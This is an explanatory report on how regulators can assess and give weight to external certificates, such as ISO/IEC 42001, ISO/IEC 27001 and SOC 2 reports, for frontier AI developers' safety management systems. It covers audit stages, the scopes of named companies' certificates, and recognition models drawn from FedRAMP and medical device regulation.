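# Recognising external certifications for AI developers' safety management systems

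## What does a certificate for a safety management system attest?

Several governments now require developers of the most capable AI models to manage the dangers those models create, and a regulator must judge whether each developer does so. The regulator can carry out a bespoke review, in which its staff read one company's records and interview its engineers to check the company against the regulator's own requirements. A developer may already hold a certificate that an outside auditor issued under an international standard, and may offer it as evidence. The regulator must then decide how much of its own review it can drop.

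A regulator recognises a certificate when it gives the certificate any effect in its own assessment, from a shorter questionnaire to a complete waiver. To decide how much effect to give it, the regulator can make a gap assessment, which compares what the certificate shows with what the regulator needs to know, requirement by requirement. For both steps, the regulator must understand what the auditor examined and what the auditor signed.

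The auditor examined a management system. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a management system as the way an organisation manages the interrelated parts of its business to achieve its objectives. These may concern product quality, environmental performance or health at work. The objective of a safety management system is to find and control the dangers of the organisation's work. The system consists of policies and roles, the procedures staff follow, the records they keep, and the reviews in which managers read those records and make changes in response.

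Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation meets the requirements of a named standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to the introduction to its Slovenian edition (SIST, 2015), certification demonstrates that the system conforms to specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The claim about policy and objectives matters most to a regulator, because the organisation sets them itself.

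The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also sorts assessments by who performs them. In its vocabulary (ISO, 2020), a company that checks itself performs a first-party assessment. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the thing assessed, and ISO counts regulators who protect the public among the bodies that represent such interests. A third party is independent of both the company and the users, and only a third party can certify. A certificate therefore comes from someone with no stake in the product's use, while a bespoke review comes from someone acting for the people the product may harm. As a result, the two assessors can look at the same records with different questions in mind.

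The word "attestation" regularly causes confusion because ISO and accountants use it differently. ISO uses it for any formal statement that somebody has shown that specified requirements are met. A note to the definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, warns that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Accountants use "attestation report" more narrowly, for an auditor's opinion on an organisation's controls. The SOC 2 report, common among software companies, is an attestation report in this sense and not a certificate. Its fuller version contains the auditor's opinion, the tests behind it and their results, so it gives the reader much more information than the face of a certificate does.

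### From application to renewal

*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a slide summary by the American accreditation body IAS, sets out the sequence that certifiers follow. An imaginary developer trains large language models, sells access to them online, and uses its newest models internally for some months before release.

The developer first proposes the certificate's scope, which is the part of its organisation, with the related activities and products, that the certificate will cover. It might include its commercial service and exclude its research division, where unreleased models run. The certifier discusses the scope with the developer and must state in the audit report whether it is appropriate, but a company may seek certification for one business line and not another. Certifiers publish lists of the organisations they have certified with the scope of each, so a regulator can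 look up what a certificate covers.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires a company to produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls in the standard that the company applies and those it leaves out, with its reasons. Two companies certified under the same standard can have quite different lists, and a regulator who has only the certificate cannot see why a company excluded a control.

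The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors review the company's documents and check whether it understands the standard, is ready for the main audit, and plans and performs internal audits and management reviews. In the second, they visit the site, interview staff, watch processes and read records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The audit covers only a sample of the available information, and the report must include a disclaimer to that effect. If our developer has released sixty model updates in a year, the auditors may read the risk reviews for only a handful.

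The visit is also cooperative. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors early enough for the client to object to one of them. The client normally supplies a guide to accompany each auditor. These arrangements are not improper, but unlike an unannounced inspection, a visit with advance notice gives a company time to conceal problems.

Where the company falls short of a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They may not suggest a cause or a remedy, because that would make them consultants. Under SIST's edition of the standard, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Releasing a single model update without a signed risk review would probably be minor. If staff skip the review whenever a launch date is close, that is major. Several minor findings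 on the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify. Before they decide, the company must have corrected every major nonconformity. If the certifier cannot verify the corrections within six months of the end of the second stage, it must repeat that stage. For minor nonconformities, a plan for correction is enough. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while known weaknesses remain uncorrected, and a regulator would learn of them from the audit report, not the certificate.

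The certificate usually runs for three years. According to IAS, the certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits take place on site but need not cover the full system. The auditors look at internal audits, complaints, changes and the action the company took on earlier findings. A year is a long interval for a frontier developer, which may release several models between visits. The certifier can also visit at short notice after a complaint or a significant change, but only if someone notices the change.

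If the company stops meeting the requirements or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate, which is invalid during the suspension. If the company does not fix the problem, normally within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the failing part. A reduced scope deserves a regulator's attention because the company remains certified, but certification audits no longer cover the part that failed.

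The summary also states, "A management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit." The auditors do consider whether the system enables the company to meet its legal duties. In practice, they check that the company has a working way to identify the laws that apply to it and act on them. They leave it to others, most obviously the regulator, to determine whether the company has complied with a given statute.

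### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can issue a certificate, but an accredited certifier has had a national body formally confirm that it is fit to do the work. The ISO definition of accreditation, as given in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, covers the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The national accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the certifier assesses the company. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the requirements for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets those for accreditation bodies.

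Accreditation bodies are at the top of the chain, and Carnahan and Phelps note that they attest to their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, which is a first-party declaration. Accreditors from other countries check their work through peer evaluation. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run this system worldwide. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), it replaces both the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certifiers, and a sister body for laboratories. Its members accept one another's accreditations under one recognition arrangement, and IAF advises regulators to prepare to cite that arrangement in their laws.

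Accreditation is useful to a regulator facing a certificate from an unfamiliar foreign certifier. But it is evidence only that the certifier is generally able to do such audits, since the accreditor does not audit the developer again.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers all kinds of management systems, and an auditor who knows food hygiene may know nothing about machine learning. In July 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) explains in its catalogue entry that auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge and clear rules of their own. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, refers to a new certification market. ISO/IEC 42001 had come out about a year and a half earlier, so the first certifiers to issue certificates under it had no published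 AI-specific requirements to follow.

Under the final draft of the new rules (ISO, 2025), a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not perform their internal audits, and the draft expressly forbids doing so under the name "inspection" or "assessment". The certifier must define the knowledge it expects of the people who plan audits, carry them out and decide on certificates. A team may supply this knowledge jointly, since one person will seldom have all of it.

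It is less clear how well this fits a frontier developer. The draft describes an auditor's technical area by field of AI, such as image recognition or language processing, and by application, such as fraud detection or healthcare. Judging whether a company has properly tested a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon takes rarer expertise. The certifier must match the team to the client, so the rules allow for such expertise, but a regulator would have to ask who was on the team. Audit time raises a similar doubt, because the draft's annex bases it on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments. Headcount is a reasonable measure of how much organisation there is to audit but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, since a few hundred people can build a very capable one.

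### Certifying a process and certifying a product

A product certifier examines the product, usually by testing it, and vouches that it meets a specification. A different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, governs that work. A management system certifier examines how the organisation works and vouches for that. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one of its inputs, to avoid testing the same thing twice, but the certificate still does not attest that the product meets a specification. According to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and not the placing of a specific system on the market.

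The food sector has dealt with this distinction for longer. In a joint statement on ISO 22000, the standard for food safety management, IAF and ISO explain that certification does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product, that anyone has certified its products, or that the certifier has verified full regulatory compliance. They presumably spelled this out because buyers and officials were making these mistakes.

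A well-run process can produce something unsafe, most simply because the company's own objectives are too weak. If our imaginary developer sets a lax limit on how much help a model may give an attacker, then measures every model carefully against that limit, keeps excellent records and reviews them each quarter, its system will work as designed and still produce a dangerous model. A standard may also miss the hazard. Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard covering only the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no confidence in the pot, because the heating element may be faulty. Finally, a team can follow a sound procedure correctly but use a test that does not detect what it should. This is a current concern with AI models, whose abilities testers often underestimate at first.

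*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath it. It had lost track of where the person was, and the remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. The taxi was programmed to pull over, so the fault lay partly in what the designers had specified. The case shows how many layers of a system a management audit would have to cover, though it does not test a certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 was not published until that December.

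The same researchers broke the standard into 159 audit questions and applied their method to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. They found that 89.9% of the audit entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached their category of high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when they varied the definition of high assurance. The figures illustrate how widely practice can vary among entries that conform, but they don't show how real firms would perform, because the company is fictional and the researchers designed the scale.

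Regulators still have reason to consider a developer's processes. Carnahan and Phelps point out that an inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected. An AI model changes with every update, so inspecting one version generally does not show that the next one conforms. A company that reliably looks for problems will also look for them in its next model. IAF and ISO make roughly this claim for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. They say certification should give confidence that the organisation has identified and manages the processes it needs to achieve conforming products. AI has no agreed test of a safe product, so evidence about processes may be among the better evidence available.

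Laws such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to manage the risks that people will use a model to cause mass harm, that a model will escape its developer's control, and that thieves will take its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run it. A developer describes how it assesses and limits these risks in a frontier AI framework, a published document whose contents some statutes now prescribe. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors measure a client against both the management system standard and the client's own documented processes, so they will examine the framework if the developer has included it in the management system within the certificate's scope. If the framework belongs to a research division outside that scope, the auditors may never have read it.

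## Which certificates do AI developers hold, and what do they cover?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all report that they meet ISO/IEC 42001. All five also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. They publicise these documents mainly to business customers, and the scopes mostly match the products those customers buy.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

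The standard has ten clauses, and the substantive requirements start at clause 4, according to Openlayer, a vendor of AI evaluation software. Clause 4 requires the company to define the scope of its AI activities. Clause 5 requires top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. The company carries out its plans under clause 8, checks them through internal audits and management reviews under clause 9, and corrects problems under clause 10.

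Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, so a company certified under either of those already has much of what it needs. Much of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would therefore be similar at a company in any industry. The parts specific to AI are two assessments in clause 6 and a list of controls in an annex.

In the AI risk assessment, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It identifies risks, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, compares the results with its criteria and decides what to treat first. In the AI system impact assessment, the company must work out how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and must take the findings into account in its risk assessment. Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact.

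Suppose the imaginary developer from the previous section is about to release a model that writes persuasive telephone scripts. Its risk assessment might list lawsuits, lost customers and harm to the public. Its impact assessment would have to consider pensioners whom fraudsters could call using the scripts. An auditor can check that the developer did both assessments, that competent people carried them out and that managers acted on the results. But the standard sets no level at which the harm becomes too great to release the model. As Dhiman points out, it leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

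Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. According to Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, they cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessments, life cycle processes, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems and relations with third parties. The life cycle group is the largest, with nine controls, and comes closest to model safety. Under one of these controls, the developer defines how it will verify and validate an AI system, and by what criteria. The developer chooses the tests and the pass marks, and the auditor checks that it has documented and used them.

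Companies can leave controls out, and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* rightly says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", but each omission needs a reason in the statement of applicability. A regulator who wants to read the reasons needs the right version of the statement, which the certificate may identify. For example, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere, which runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028, lists version 1.2 of the statement, dated 4 June 2025. A regulator can ask for that version and then ask what the company has changed since.

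### Security certificates, and a framework without one

ISO/IEC 27001 has the same clauses 4 to 10 but a narrower purpose, which is to keep information confidential, accurate and available. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls on matters such as access rights, encryption and staff screening. For a frontier developer, the standard is most relevant to the theft of model weights, provided the certificate's scope includes the computers that hold them. Cloud companies often add ISO/IEC 27017 for cloud security, ISO/IEC 27018 for personal data in the cloud, and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy.

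Accountants prepare SOC 2 reports using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the others to include. A Type I report gives an opinion on how the controls were designed on a single date. A Type II report is more useful because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period.

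The latest Type II report on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. It includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's output is complete and accurate. The previous report's period began on 1 January 2025, so the two together cover eighteen months without a gap. A regulator who reads the latest report in December 2026 would have no auditor's opinion on anything after June.

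The AI Risk Management Framework, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary guidance, and nobody can hold a certificate under it. It has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibility), Map (understanding a system and its setting), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results). In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which Dhiman summarises as twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. One of the twelve is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on that point the framework is closer to a frontier regulator's concerns than either of the ISO standards.

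Microsoft describes NIST's four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as the pillars of its responsible AI programme. Any company can make a similar statement, and without an outside check it is a first-party declaration. Microsoft also holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some of the products the programme governs, so auditors have probably seen part of the programme at work, but they assessed it against the ISO standard, not NIST's framework.

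### The certificates on record

Amazon was the first of the five to be certified, with an ISO 42001 certificate for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), dating from November 2024 (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). Google announced its certificate that December (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic followed in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and Microsoft in March. All four certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific rules for certifiers.

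| Developer | First ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certifier | Scope, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Schellman | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, Amazon Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named in the announcement | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | "our AI management system"; the announcement refers readers to the certificate |
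| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; later also Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot and others |
| OpenAI | No date on its security page | Not named on its security page | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |

The table leaves out Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, but any of them may still hold certificates. A regulator dealing with one of them should ask for the certificate number and check it with the certifier.

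AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes Amazon's certificate as covering the company's "AI management process over a specified scope of services". Those services include Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, and Q Business, a workplace assistant. They also include Textract, which reads scanned documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and these two are hardly frontier AI. Amazon's own family of large models does not appear by name in Patil's list. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, which lists the services under its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and related ones, shows a smaller exclusion for Bedrock that concerns its marketplace. All features of a service are in scope unless AWS specifically excludes them, so a regulator has to check the exclusions given in brackets.

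Google's description names two large product groups and an app. It does not name Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models, although the certificate may treat some of DeepMind's work as part of supplying the app. The security documents also cover products that customers can use. The Gemini app obtained ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SOC 3 compliance on web and mobile during 2024, according to Google Workspace Updates (2024), and by May 2026 Google Cloud's compliance list included the service that gives businesses access to its generative models.

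Anthropic's announcement matters more to a frontier regulator because it mentions the company's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that the certification "builds on" this and other existing work. That could mean that the auditors examined the policy as one of the company's documented processes, or only that Anthropic regards both as achievements. A regulator could start by checking the scope on the certificate, which Anthropic says it has posted on its Trust Center, and the audit report would probably settle the question. In a help article about its commercial products, Anthropic also lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Types I and II. It covers its consumer products in a separate article.

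Public registers vary in how much detail they give. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, without a certifier or scope. That date is nine months off the certification date. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company, certificate number or standard. BSI, a certifier, publishes the scope in its entry for Microsoft Limited, whose ISO/IEC 27001 certificate runs to March 2028. The scope includes "Azure Cloud & AI", "Human Resources", "GSOC" and "RE&F". An outsider would have to ask Microsoft which teams and buildings the abbreviations stand for, and whether a British company's certificate covers the American engineers who run the service.

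Microsoft's record also shows how much can change while a certificate is in force. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot passed its second consecutive audit with no nonconformities, this time with no suggestions for improvement either. Since the first certificate, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model, added Anthropic's Claude models as an option, shortened its responsible AI assessments by merging review steps, and brought Copilot Studio under the same management system. The article calls the result a recertification, but an audit after one year is normally a surveillance audit, so the term may overstate the result.

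OpenAI and Anthropic built the models in that example, and Microsoft reviewed them for security and privacy before adding them. The Copilot certificate therefore covers how Microsoft chooses, configures and supervises models inside its product, not how OpenAI trained GPT-5. The number of certified products can also mislead. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* counts eight Microsoft products with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, two of them versions of Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version as in scope. It also tells customers where to find the certificate and the audit report, which is the more valuable of the two.

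A company can have a certificate cover models instead of services. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe a certificate, again from Schellman, for the management system of IBM's Granite language models. Granite is not among the most capable model families, but the certificate shows that the standard allows developers to name the models they train.

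### One scope statement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's is the most interesting of the five descriptions because it does mention models. The ISO 42001 entry on its *Security & privacy* page is a single sentence under the heading "Our accreditations", although strictly speaking, accreditation is something certifiers receive. The list mixes certificates with a SOC 2 report and a listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry with a badge that reads "Self-Assessment".

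OpenAI says it "maintains" an AI management system under ISO 42001, which a company can do without any auditor having seen the system. OpenAI also displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified", so a certificate presumably exists, but a regulator would still need to know who issued it, who accredited the issuer, when it expires and which of OpenAI's legal entities it names.

Next comes the coverage: "OpenAI’s consumer and business AI products and models". This is wider than the company's security certificates. On the same page, OpenAI limits its ISO/IEC 27001 certification to systems supporting its programming interface, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, none of which is the ordinary consumer ChatGPT. (The boundary has moved or the descriptions differ, because OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, marks six products as in scope for both ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2,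 among them the coding assistant Codex. That table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.)

It is unclear whether "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products. If it does, the system covers the models that OpenAI supplies to consumers and businesses. If not, it covers OpenAI's models in general, including unreleased ones. The first reading seems more natural, and a developer that wanted credit for managing its unreleased models would have good reason to say so directly.

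The last phrase, "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider", uses terms from ISO's vocabulary. A producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, and a provider supplies products or services that use them. The word "producer" is good evidence that the management system covers development, so it probably covers training a model for ChatGPT. The standard also includes the role of AI customer, an organisation that uses an AI product or service, but OpenAI does not list that role. When its researchers use a new model to write code or run experiments months before release, the company is arguably the model's user. Its auditors may have treated this use as part of development, or they may not have examined it.

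So the public wording supports a claim that the certificate covers training, at least for models that reach a product. The wording is unclear about internal research use and unreleased models, and two people at the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether they are covered. The certificate might give a fuller scope that resolves this, and the statement of applicability would show whether OpenAI applied the controls on the use of AI systems. The trust portal lists a document labelled "ISO SoA", the usual abbreviation for such a statement, but doesn't specify which ISO standard it belongs to.

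The certificate relevant to theft is the narrower one. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers the management systems that support named services. The weights of an unreleased model on a research cluster don't yet support any of those services, though they may be the most valuable thing the company owns. If the research cluster shares access controls with the commercial systems, the auditors may have tested some of the protections around those weights. If the cluster has its own controls, the certificate gives a regulator no reason to skip reviewing them.

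## In what ways can a regulator accept an outside certificate?

A regulator that knows exactly what a certificate covers must still decide how much to rely on it. It can ignore the certificate, or accept it as sufficient and never send an official to the company. Most real schemes fall between these extremes.

The usual argument for recognition is that companies should not have to pass the same audit twice. Until February 2026, many medical device makers had to meet both the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality regulation and ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for devices, although the two differed little. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which rebuilt the regulation around ISO 13485, estimates the net saving at about $532 million a year. The FDA does not accept certificates in place of its inspections under this rule,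 so the saving comes from having one set of requirements and is a better argument for common standards than for recognising certificates.

Inspectors' time is also scarce, and a routine visit that repeats a recent outside audit is a poor use of it. FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*, a 2026 proposal from the US government's cloud security programme, compares costs and revenue for small purchases. A security review can cost a federal agency tens of thousands of dollars. If 500 employees use a service at $10 a month each, the provider takes in $60,000 a year, and the profit would cover only a fraction of one security engineer's salary. Neither side has much reason to do a full review, so the agency does without the tool.

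This argument is weaker for frontier AI, where there are few developers to inspect and much depends on each. The shortage there is of expertise in testing models, which the certifier's auditors may also lack.

Companies that sell in several countries gain the most from recognition, because otherwise each country's regulator may send its own team to the same site. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) exists to avoid this duplication by having one audit serve the regulators of five countries.

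### Six forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form of recognition | What the developer must prove | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No weight | That it meets every requirement | Everything |
| Background evidence | The same, though the audit report may shorten the questions | Everything, with a better idea of where to look |
| Ground for fewer inspections | That a recent audit found no serious problem | Inspect after a complaint or an incident, and bring back routine visits |
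| Temporary or low-tier approval | That it has a recent audit and meets a short list of extra requirements, with full proof to follow | Restrict the use, demand reports, and end the approval |
| Presumption of compliance | That the certificate covers the legal duty in question | Inspect, and prove a breach |
| Full substitution | That the certificate is valid | Supervise the outside body, or stop relying on it |

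The fourth and fifth forms differ in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a law requires the imaginary developer to report serious incidents, and an inspector finds its incident log suspiciously short. Without a presumption, the developer has to explain the log, and any doubt counts against it. If there is a presumption, the regulator has to show that incidents are missing, which requires access to the underlying records. The EU attaches this kind of presumption to the standards it cites under its product laws.

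A regulator can also let an outside certificate fully replace its own check. In the United States, private accreditation can stand in for a government survey of hospitals, and many countries let private societies issue ships' safety certificates. The regulator then mainly influences the body that does the checking, and has much less influence over the company.

The order is only approximate, because who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from who inspects. A regulator can presume compliance and still inspect every quarter. It can also keep the burden on the company but excuse it from routine inspections, in which case officials may not visit for years. The second arrangement is probably riskier if the company itself has not noticed the danger.

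A certificate can be useful to a regulator even as background evidence. The regulator needs only the power to ask for the audit report, and it gives up none of its powers by using the report this way. If the report records two late risk reviews, for example, inspectors can start with the team that was late.

### FedRAMP: a temporary approval at the lowest tier

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, collects security information about cloud services so that federal agencies do not each have to gather it themselves. An agency that wants to use a service must still issue its own Authorization to Operate, in which a senior official accepts the risk. FedRAMP has warned that people confuse its approval with this authorization, and that agency officials may adopt a service in the mistaken belief that FedRAMP or another agency is overseeing its security, sometimes without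 reading the information collected.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, told FedRAMP in memorandum M-24-15 to draw up criteria for accepting widely recognised outside frameworks. The memorandum also lets FedRAMP designate certifications "that can serve as a full FedRAMP authorization, if appropriate". FedRAMP has used this power far less than it could.

FedRAMP (2026) released RFC-0022 on 13 January and took comments until 26 February. The proposal offered a temporary approval at the lowest tier to any service that had a current assessment under one of six frameworks:

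- SOC 2 Type II
- ISO/IEC 27001
- HITRUST, which is common in health care
- GovRAMP, a counterpart of FedRAMP for state governments
- CMMC Level 2, the Pentagon's scheme for its contractors
- FedRAMP Ready, the programme's own label for services that had passed a readiness check

The provider also had to map the assessment to at least thirteen of FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does. For each indicator, the provider would write a brief explanation and link to the audit material that supported it. For the indicator on logging changes, for example, a provider with a SOC 2 report would state how it records changes to its systems and link to the auditor's test of that control. If the report did not clearly cover an indicator, such as the one on login methods that resist phishing, the provider had to supply new information and mark it as not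 independently audited.

Every applicant would have had such gaps, because four of the thirteen indicators concerned dealings with FedRAMP itself, such as keeping an inbox for its security messages, which a commercial auditor would probably not have checked. The mapping therefore served as a small gap assessment by the provider itself. FedRAMP did not require a second assessor, but the provider had to make its full audit materials available to agencies.

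Under FedRAMP's proposal, the provider would have had to obtain a full validation within twelve months of the first agency's approval. Agencies would have had to limit themselves to pilots and uses of negligible or very low risk. A provider that broke a requirement once would have received public notice and three months to fix the problem. After a second failure it would have lost its approval for at least three months, and after a third FedRAMP would have suspended it from its public Marketplace for at least a year. FedRAMP also wrote it was not granting "reciprocity", meaning it did not treat any of the six frameworks as equal to its own.

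After the comments, FedRAMP announced its changes on 3 March in notice NTC-0007, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026). The new approval became "Class A", the lowest of four classes. FedRAMP would accept SOC 2 Type II first, because agencies already used it most often for their own pilots, then add other frameworks depending on demand and the length of the review queue. It dropped the twelve-month deadline and would instead give providers two years from their first Marketplace listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class.

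Commenters had also questioned the quality and reliability of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP did not dispute this, but answered that Class A exists to draw companies towards a stricter certification, which they would need before any agency used them for more than a low-risk pilot. That answer is reasonable as long as the approval is temporary and the use is minor, so the time limits matter.

FedRAMP (2026) put the final requirements into its Consolidated Rules on 24 June. They accept three of the six frameworks: SOC 2 Type II, GovRAMP, and FedRAMP's own earlier assessments, including FedRAMP Ready. ISO/IEC 27001, HITRUST and CMMC are not included. GovRAMP and FedRAMP are government schemes, so SOC 2 is the only commercial audit that now counts. A company whose only certificate is ISO/IEC 27001 cannot use this route, though FedRAMP may still add the standard. Besides SOC 2's popularity, FedRAMP may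 also have started with it because reviewers can check the auditor's work in the report. Applicants must submit the complete report and a schedule for the next one.

The provider must have completed the outside assessment within the past twelve months. It must also meet 24 FedRAMP rules, seven of which are specific security indicators on subjects such as staff training, network traffic and passwordless login. For each rule, FedRAMP wants a summary that a reviewer can follow without searching the audit report, and says that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful". An independent check of the package is optional. The provider remains responsible for everything in it, including what consultants wrote.

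Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), an approved Class A provider must report every three months on changes to its service, vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, and incidents affecting federal data. After an incident, it must send a final report within three business days. But FedRAMP relies on the underlying framework for the recurring audit, so for most applicants the only outsider who tests the controls is still an accountant hired by the provider.

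FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) gives a provider two years from its first listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class. If the provider misses that deadline, FedRAMP removes the listing until it schedules one. FedRAMP (2026) also advises agencies not to authorise a Class A service for more than twelve months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class. In a July blog post, FedRAMP (2026) described the twelve months more strictly, as the time a provider has to begin moving up once it has a federal customer. A provider can meet the two-year deadline just by scheduling an assessment, and one that is moving slowly could still count as "actively seeking" a higher class.

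FedRAMP's approval also limits what agencies can demand. FedRAMP attaches a "presumption of adequacy" to each class, which for Class A covers pilots, testing, and very low-risk uses such as processing public information. Agencies may ask any certified provider to clarify its material, but they may not demand more than FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. So although FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 report only provisionally and with stated doubts, an agency needs a formal reason to ask for more. This restriction does little harm while the uses are minor, but in a scheme for riskier activities it would attach a strong presumption to weak evidence.

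Few companies have used the route so far. FedRAMP granted the first Class A certification on 25 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. By early November there were seven, as FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had entered the wider certification process. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government already held pilot certifications in higher classes. These approvals concern the protection of government data and have no bearing on what a model can help its users do.

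### Medical devices: accepting an audit, and adopting a standard

The FDA has tried a lighter form of recognition, in which a good audit earns a company fewer inspections. In a pilot that began in 2012, a manufacturer could submit an ISO 13485 audit report. According to the FDA's *Guidance Medical Device ISO 13485:2003 Voluntary Audit Report Submission*, agency staff then judged whether the findings left only a minimal probability that the plant would produce defective devices. If so, they could exempt the plant from routine inspections for one year from the last day of the audit. A certificate would not have been enough, because the FDA based its decision on the report itself, including the auditors' criticisms.

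The FDA later concluded that the pilot had shown it was feasible to use such reports in place of routine inspections. SRA's *US FDA Kills Voluntary ISO Audit Program For Medtech* reported that the agency ended the pilot after three years to focus on MDSAP.

MDSAP works on the same principle but gives regulators more control. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and the EU takes part only as an observer. A recognised auditing organisation visits the manufacturer once and audits it against ISO 13485 and each country's additional requirements. The FDA compared ISO 13485 with its own regulation and found that it needed to add very little. Each regulator concerned then reviews the audit report independently, according to Mafnas in *FDA’s Utilization of MDSAP Audits*.

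The FDA accepts these reports only in place of its routine inspections. It still inspects a participating firm when it has a specific cause for concern, to follow up an earlier violation, and before or after it approves certain products. Products that emit radiation are also subject to separate inspections. *FDA Inspection Program for MDSAP-participating Firms* (Chen, 2018) also lists checks on clinical research and inspections by other parts of the agency.

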